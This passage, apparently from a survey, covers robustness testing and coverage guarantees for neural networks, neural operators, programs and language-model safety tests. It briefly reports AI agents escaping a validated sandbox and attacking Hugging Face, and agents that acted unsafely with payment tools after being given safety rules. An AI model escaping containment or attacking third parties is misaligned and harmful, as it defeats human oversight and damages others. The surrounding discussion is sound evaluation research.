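| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tried | not tried | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tried | not tried | 1.4% |

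The first three rows are medians over pairs of classes. An image passes the zero-failure test if none of 2,000 random changes flips its label. We can then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.15 per cent of changes drawn this way flip it. In the first three rows, more than 99 per cent of the attackable images passed with random changes twice as long as the attack, although the attack itself flips every one of them. In an example from *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues, 2024), a picture of a cat kept its label in 1,917 of 2,000 trials with pixel changes of up to 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

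Still, random changes succeeded far more often than they would if the boundary were flat. Under the flat model, a random change ten times as long as the attack's has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of succeeding on a CIFAR-10 image, so 2,000 tries should almost never produce a success, but they did for 41 per cent of the attackable images. Either the real boundaries curve around the images or the attacks missed much shorter changes.

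Adding even large random changes during training on CIFAR-10 left the networks about as easy to attack and made them considerably less accurate. Sutton and colleagues also show that random tests do work when the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. A moderate margin allows a classifier to pass the random tests even though a chosen change still defeats it.

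Random tests can certify a ball if we change the classifier. *Randomised smoothing* replaces the original network's answer with the majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95 per cent confident that the label has a probability of at least 99.9 per cent under this noise. Moving the input by r reduces this at worst to the probability that a standard normal variable is below 3.09 − r/σ, so the label keeps its majority for every r below 3.09σ. This guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network. On a 784-pixel image, the noise has a typical length of 28σ, nine times the certified radius, and the network has to recognise images despite it.

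### Attacks on models that take functions as input

Neural operators can also fail under deliberately chosen input changes that random tests rarely find. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four models of a heat exchanger. The models take the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flow through the wall at 100 points, and predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. On ordinary test data, all four had errors of 1.3 to 1.5 per cent.

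The attack changes a few of the 102 inputs, each by at most one unit on a standardised scale and within physical limits. It uses a trial-and-error search that needs only the model's outputs and takes about two minutes. The second column of the table gives the share of 310 test cases in which changing at most three inputs produced an error above 30 per cent. The third gives the largest error in any attack, with up to ten inputs changed:

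| Model | Error above 30% | Largest error | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 94.5% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 25.2% | 37.0% | 1.0 |
| NOMAD | 22.6% | 47.7% | 31 |
| MIMONet | 13.1% | 38.3% | 32 |

With 50 random changes per case under the same limits, only 1.0 per cent of the S-DeepONet cases went above 30 per cent. Changing a single input never pushed any model above 40 per cent.

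The last column is (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ², where sᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to input i. It would be 102 if every input mattered equally. POD-DeepONet responds almost entirely to the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and hardly at all to the 100 wall values. A tester could cover speed and temperature with a small two-dimensional grid, but would first need a proof that the wall values never matter much, which measurements at 50 input points only suggest.

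These errors may overstate how inaccurate the models are. Roy and colleagues describe the 62.8 per cent as the difference between the attacked and the original prediction. But raising the inlet speed from 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second, as in one of their examples, changes the real flow, so an accurate model's prediction should change too.

Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, avoids this problem by recomputing the true solution for every altered input with a conventional equation solver. A perfect model then has zero error under any attack. The choice makes a large difference to what an attack finds. For Burgers' equation, Sun limited the size of the change and compared searches with two different goals, measuring the true error each time:

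| Limit on the change | Search for a large change in the output | Search for a large true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.726 |

Someone who ran only the first search would conclude that the error hardly depends on the size of the change. For one Navier–Stokes input, the second search raised the error from 34.8 to 263.9.

Sun then trained models on the attacked inputs paired with their correct solutions. For Burgers' equation, this reduced the extra loss caused by a new attack from 0.0092 to 0.0031, whereas training on randomly changed inputs with correct solutions reduced it only to 0.0080. For Darcy flow, training on attacked inputs cut the extra loss by a factor of almost six, but the model was not the most accurate on unaltered data.

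Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, tried several defences on Burgers' equation with 64 grid points. They also compared each prediction with the true solution for the altered input. The attack adds a smooth bump up to 0.3 high, which is 30 to 60 per cent of the input's typical peak, and searches for the worst height and position. Every model had the same budget of 600 simulations:

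| Defence | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps in the training data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| A filter that compresses the input | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Training data aimed at weaknesses found by attacks | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Targeted data and filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The last row looks odd because the error is lower with the attack than without it. The attacker may choose a bump of height zero, so the worst attack on a given input cannot reduce its error. Either the two columns average over different inputs or the search missed the worst bumps. The defences clearly helped against this search, but 0.83 per cent isn't an upper limit on the error under attack. The bumps have only two parameters, height and position, so a tester could get an upper limit for any given starting function by using a grid over them as a small cover, if someone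 could bound how fast the error changes.

All these experiments use fixed grids, and failures carry over to functions more easily than passes do. Interpolating the grid values of a failing input gives a function on which the model is wrong, provided the solver is accurate there. Running the solver on a finer grid can check its accuracy. This check is worth doing for Sun's attacks on Burgers' equation and Navier–Stokes, because their perturbations oscillate rapidly and grids represent rapid oscillations least accurately.

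A failed attack, by contrast, shows only that one search on one grid found nothing. A 64-point grid can represent waves of at most 32 cycles across the domain, so the search never tries higher frequencies. As Sun's adversarial training proceeded, the attacks found changes at increasingly high frequencies. A fixed grid limits how high those frequencies can go, but a ball of functions contains waves of arbitrarily high frequency.

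### Coverage of operating conditions

Engineers who test vehicles and trains usually define coverage by operating conditions. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system has to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) divides each property into classes (calm, weak, moderate or strong wind, for example) and assigns a probability to every combination. The tester then draws test cases from this model.

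Wiesbrock uses a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs to illustrate why the probabilities matter. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers can correct their results by reweighting them.

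Wiesbrock also gives formulas for when to stop testing. The zero-failure test needs relatively few tests but often rejects good systems. If the limit is 0.1 per cent and the true failure rate is half that, 3,000 tests will include at least one failure 78 per cent of the time. Wiesbrock's second formula limits the chance of rejecting a system that fails at half the permitted rate and the chance of accepting one that fails at the full rate. Limiting each chance to 5 per cent takes about 31,500 tests, and the system may then fail a few of them. Very low failure rates take many tests to establish with either formula. Showing that a train misses at most one person in a million takes about three million random tests without a miss.

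Random testing gives a statistical guarantee only for the modelled distribution. If 1 per cent of real situations involve something that the model leaves out, a bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate becomes about 1.1 per cent, because the system might fail in all of them. Random tests can also miss rare classes of input that the model includes. A combination with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 draws.

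An average failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the groups are equally common, the system meets an overall limit of one in 10⁸ but exceeds that limit for people with dark skin. Testing a separate sample from each group solves this problem, and at that limit it takes about 300 million tests per group.

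Ideally, every situation in a class would have the same failure rate, though Wiesbrock concedes that classes this fine are hardly possible to arrange systematically. Even then, one pass would not rule out failures elsewhere in the class, whereas it would in a test ball.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of disturbances instead. Three disturbances, such as blur, contrast and zoom, with six levels of severity each (including none), give 216 combinations. Each test applies one combination to a set of images and records the share that the model still classifies correctly. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two disturbances and trains a second model to predict the results of the other 125.

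If disturbances acted independently, we could predict their combined effect by multiplying success rates, and rates of 90, 80 and 70 per cent would give 50.4 per cent. Disturbances often interact, so Arif and colleagues train a model to predict it instead. On four image tasks and one language task, more than 90 per cent of the model's estimates were within 10 percentage points of the measured value, and it reduced computation by 60 to 80 per cent.

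This gives a useful summary of average accuracy, but no guarantee. Tests with predicted results have not been run, and even with a measured score of 98 per cent, 2 per cent of the images failed. The grid also leaves out severities between the levels. An older approach, combinatorial testing, chooses tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. It resembles the covering designs for sets of pixels, where verifying a block also verifies every smaller set inside it, but passing the tests for every pair of disturbances does not guarantee passing a combination of three.

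### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards on neural-network robustness cover proofs and statistics in separate parts. Part 1, the technical report ISO/IEC (2021), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft. The text dates from December 2025, and ISO/IEC recorded the close of voting on it in April 2026.

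The draft requires developers to define the domain of use and the disturbances they expect, choose test data that represent them, and set and justify a threshold before testing. In one of its methods, a system counts as robust to a disturbance if the share of failed tests is below the threshold. The rule sets no minimum number of tests and no confidence level. A system that passes ten tests out of ten meets a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but those ten passes show only that its failure rate is below 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A developer who wants a guarantee also has to calculate how many tests it requires.

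Another method estimates the probability of rare violations in stages. The tester finds inputs with fairly low scores, searches near them for lower ones, and multiplies the fractions of inputs that pass each stage. With 20 stages that each pass one input in ten, the method can estimate a probability of 10⁻²⁰. This works when scores fall gradually towards a failure. If the score is constant except for a narrow dip, the scores outside the dip don't show where to search.

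The draft says that these probability estimates, unlike some formal methods, are "not sound", but that they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. It also includes methods that estimate a local Lipschitz constant from samples, but recommends using them only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

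## Covering programs and text prompts

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The smallest possible change to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token, whereas a pixel in an image can be made slightly brighter. If the list has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. This set is finite, so it is compact under every metric and always has a finite cover. The metric determines whether the cover can be smaller than the set.

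Suppose any two different prompts are a distance of 1 apart. A ball of radius below 1 then contains only the prompt at its centre, so covering the set means testing every prompt. A Lipschitz constant L doesn't help, because in this metric L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. If scores range from −1 to 1, L is 2, and even a perfect score gives a certified radius of only 0.5.

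Testing every prompt is feasible when the interface allows few of them. A booking form that builds the prompt from five menus of 20 options can produce 3.2 million prompts, and a tester could run them all. (Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one run per prompt settles the matter only with the randomness switched off.)

Another option is to count the positions at which two prompts differ, as in the attacks that change a few pixels. The balls are then larger:

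| Tokens that may change | Prompts in one ball | Balls needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ |
| 1 | about 5 × 10⁷ | about 10⁴⁶⁹¹ |
| 100 | about 10⁶¹⁰ | about 10⁴⁰⁸⁹ |

A guarantee for a whole ball would also be hard to get, since one token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a request.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the scores for the next token depend continuously on those numbers. But real prompts are isolated points, so a test ball is useful only if it contains more than one of them. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer of ordinary accuracy had a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which makes every ball too small to reach a second prompt. The model also chooses a token at each step, so its output jumps where two tokens tie for the highest score, as a classifier's label does at a decision boundary.

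### Continuity in software

Engineers discussed this problem long before language models existed. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why he had resigned from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme on computing. He thought nobody would ever be able to trust the software, partly because engineers' usual ways of ruling out surprises don't work on programs.

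One of those ways is continuity. In an analog system, such as an electrical circuit operating within its normal range, small changes in the input cause correspondingly small changes in the output. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes and 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 30. A program that handles 20 records and 40 records correctly may still contain a line that deletes everything when there are exactly 30. (Continuity alone would still allow a narrow dip between two tests. The word "correspondingly" makes Parnas's condition closer to a Lipschitz constant.)

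The other way is to test every state, which worked for digital systems before computers because they had few states. Computer hardware has many more, but it is largely made of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has even more states and little repetition. Parnas expected this difference to remain even as technology improved.

In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) show that many everyday programs are continuous and some are Lipschitz, contrary to the general claim that software isn't continuous. Sorting is a simple example. If every number in a list changes by at most 0.1, every entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 0.1. A program that returns the position of the smallest number isn't continuous, because a tiny change can make its answer jump when two numbers are nearly equal.

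A program that branches can still be continuous within each branch, like the hybrid system that Julius and colleagues simulated. Parnas says that engineers can verify many such physical systems by analysing each operating state separately. A tester could cover the inputs to each branch of a program in the same way, but a program with thirty independent yes-or-no choices has about a billion paths. The approach also needs inputs that can change by small amounts, such as prices or temperatures, so it doesn't carry over directly to text.

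### Sequences with the same beginning

If prompts can be any length, the set of prompts is infinite, and whether it can be compact depends on the metric. If any two different prompts are distance 1 apart, finitely many balls of radius less than 1 cover only finitely many prompts.

Now let the distance between two different sequences be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens before they first differ, so that sequences with a long shared beginning are close. A closed ball of radius 2⁻ⁿ contains all sequences that share their first n tokens with its center, so 50,000ⁿ such balls cover the set of all infinite sequences. The set is also complete. If the terms of a sequence of sequences get arbitrarily close together, they eventually agree on the first token, then on the first two, and so on, and these tokens form the limit. Since the set is complete and finitely many balls cover it at each radius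 2⁻ⁿ, it is compact.

The cover is no smaller than before, because clearing every possible 1,000-token beginning still takes 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ balls. The metric also suits language models badly, because two prompts that differ only in their thousandth token are just 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ apart. If that token changes the score by 1, L is at least 5 × 10³⁰⁰.

For some programs, though, this kind of compactness allows a complete check of infinitely many inputs. Consider a program that reads an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and always eventually answers yes or no. *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation* (Escardó, 2008) calls a set *exhaustible* if an algorithm can determine in finite time whether such a program answers yes on every member. The set of infinite binary sequences is exhaustible. *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (Mathematics and Computation, 2007) credits Ulrich Berger with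 the first program to do this check, in 1990.

It works because there is a limit on how far the program reads. Zunino (2007), in *Seemingly impossible Haskell programs*, points out that this limit depends only on the program and not on the sequence it is given. We can prove that the limit exists in much the same way as we prove the Heine–Borel theorem. Suppose there were no limit. Then there would be no limit for the sequences that start with 0, or no limit for those that start with 1. We can choose a first bit for which there is no limit, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue. The program can never answer on the resulting infinite sequence, because if it answered after n bits, n would be a limit for every sequence with the same first n bits. This contradicts our assumption that the program always answers.

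For example, suppose a program reads the first three bits as a number k from 0 to 7, then reads bit 4 + k and outputs yes if that bit is 0. The program never reads past the eleventh bit, so checking all 2,048 beginnings of that length is enough. A tester who can see which bits the program reads needs only 16 runs, because each run reads four bits.

A run that stops after reading four bits would give the same answer on every sequence that shares those four bits, so we can tell the size of each test ball from the run itself, without a Lipschitz constant.

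This method doesn't help with a language model, because the model normally processes every token in the prompt. No run stops early, so checking every prompt of 1,000 tokens still takes 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ runs.

The condition that the program always answers also matters when inputs can be of any length. The talk notes *Topology of Data Types* explain that nobody can search the natural numbers exhaustively, but that they fit inside a compact set that can be searched. One such set represents each number n as n ones followed by infinitely many zeros, and also includes the infinite sequence of ones. A program must then answer on that extra sequence too.

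Some programs that answer on every number don't answer on every endless sequence. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a program that takes a number n and returns 1 if some fixed computation finishes within n steps, and 0 otherwise. It returns 0 for every n exactly when the computation runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every computation. If the computation never finishes, the program never answers on the endless sequence of ones, so the exhaustive search doesn't apply to it.

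A chatbot that waits for the end of a prompt before answering has the same problem, because it never answers an endless prompt. Limiting prompt length removes the problem but makes the set of prompts finite, and a finite set could already be enumerated in principle.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several recent papers argue that no finite set of tests can show that an AI system is safe. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for every finite audit, there is a policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) that passes the audit but causes a catastrophe on some untested input. The proof picks an input that the audit leaves out and defines a policy that is catastrophic on that input and safe on every other.

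Yao assumes that the system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no outputs on a finite set of inputs, up to some large size. The proof requires much less. A 1,000-token prompt takes about 15,600 bits (2 kilobytes) to store, so even a small program could recognise one prompt and misbehave only on that prompt.

The theorem depends on the assumption that a policy may behave in any way on an untested input, whatever it does on nearby inputs. If the tester knows a Lipschitz constant, the theorem no longer holds, as the 25 tests on the unit square show. Yao defines a version of safety that uses distances between inputs, but the audit proof never uses it. The proof constructs a different policy to defeat each audit, so it doesn't show that any particular policy that has passed an audit is likely to be unsafe.

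Neglecting a limit of this kind causes an error elsewhere in the paper. Yao argues that the robustly safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, because a small change to the weights can always push the safety margin below the required level. But Yao also states in the same proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights. A margin strictly above the required level therefore stays above it under all small enough changes, so the safe settings around those weights have positive volume. For example, a network that refuses every request by a wide margin still does so after a tiny change to its weights.

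Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. One requirement is that a program eventually answers on every natural number given as input. Testing finitely many inputs cannot establish this because, as in Yao's construction, a program can answer within three steps on every number except one and run forever on that one. With a largest allowed input and a time limit, the gatekeeper could try every input.

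Pérez-Acle's main theorem applies even when the gatekeeper can read a program's code as well as test it. A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running it, but no method backed by finite, checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and run for any length of time.

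A time limit of T steps makes safety decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and observe what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the verdict is wrong if it comes early enough for the program to act on it within T steps. Similarly, a program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states and must eventually repeat itself. Checking it may still take on the order of 2ᵐ steps, so this problem, like the set of prompts, can be finite but too large to manage.

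The programs in these proofs are unusual. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs at the longest length, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. A short test is therefore usually right about random programs, although a program can always be designed to defeat it. Results for random programs are weak evidence about the programs that an AI assistant would write.

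Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that if no algorithm can decide safety for a whole class of programs, then any search for exploits with a fixed budget, however clever, finds no exploit in infinitely many of the unsafe ones. Their example of a failure that testing missed comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox. OpenAI reported that the sandbox had been tested and validated, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

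Kang and Kim note that an unsuccessful search proves safety if there is a known, computable bound on how far the search has to go. A finite cover provides such a bound.

### Measuring the coverage of prompts

Since nobody can test every prompt, some researchers measure how varied a set of test prompts is. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RACC* using the internal activity of the model under test. They run the model on 100 harmful prompts, record the activity in its middle layers and find the 64 directions in which that activity varies most. Six measures describe how widely a test set spreads along these directions. One divides the space into 32 clusters and counts how many contain at least one test prompt.

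Wei and colleagues compared their measures with older ones based on individual neurons. They started with a set of harmful prompts and added prompts of different kinds. On one benchmark, SorryBench, the average changes across three models with about seven billion parameters each were:

| Prompts added | Change in the six new measures | Change in five neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
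| Rephrased versions of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

The new measures are clearly better at ignoring padding. A developer could use them to choose a varied set of attacks from a large collection, which is one of the uses that Wei and colleagues propose.

A coverage score doesn't guarantee that a model that passes a test on one prompt will also pass on nearby prompts. The rephrasing experiment shows that rephrased prompts add little to the score, but it doesn't compare the model's answers to the original and rephrased versions. The clusters are also very large. The original prompts already reached about 27 of the 32 clusters, and adding successful attacks brought in only about two more. Unless there were very few attacks, most must have landed in clusters that already counted as covered.

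Another measure divides each of the 64 directions into ten intervals and counts how many of the 640 intervals the test prompts reach. Ten prompts could in principle reach all of them. There are 10⁶⁴ combinations of intervals, and even covering every combination would guarantee nothing without a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change within each one. The model's answer also depends on activity outside the 64 directions, so two prompts could match on all 64 values and still get different answers.

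*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with safety rules instead of distances. The researchers study agents that use tools such as email and payment systems. For each unsafe case in an existing benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would prevent it, and the researchers reduce these rules to a short list that makes every benchmark case safe. They then give the agent this list and test it on 500 new scenarios with the same tools. Any scenario that is still unsafe counts as uncovered.

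This avoids relying on similar wording, which Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider an unreliable sign that two cases expose the same weakness. It also tests directly whether fixing the known cases fixes others in the same setting. Often the others remain unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, between 12.8 and 78.0 per cent of the new scenarios were still unsafe, depending on the benchmark and the tools. In one scenario, the agent replied to the correct email but took the payment link from a different one. With GPT-5, a stronger model, 6.6 to 13.4 per cent were still unsafe across five sets of tools. These lower figures are less certain because the model that judged safety has an error rate of 8.5 per cent.

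Chen and colleagues don't claim that their scenarios cover everything. They define the uncovered rate as a share of the scenarios generated, and they found that it rises as they generate more scenarios and then levels off. They interpret this as a gradual approach to broader coverage. But a level rate means that new scenarios keep failing about as often as earlier ones, so it isn't evidence that failures are running out.
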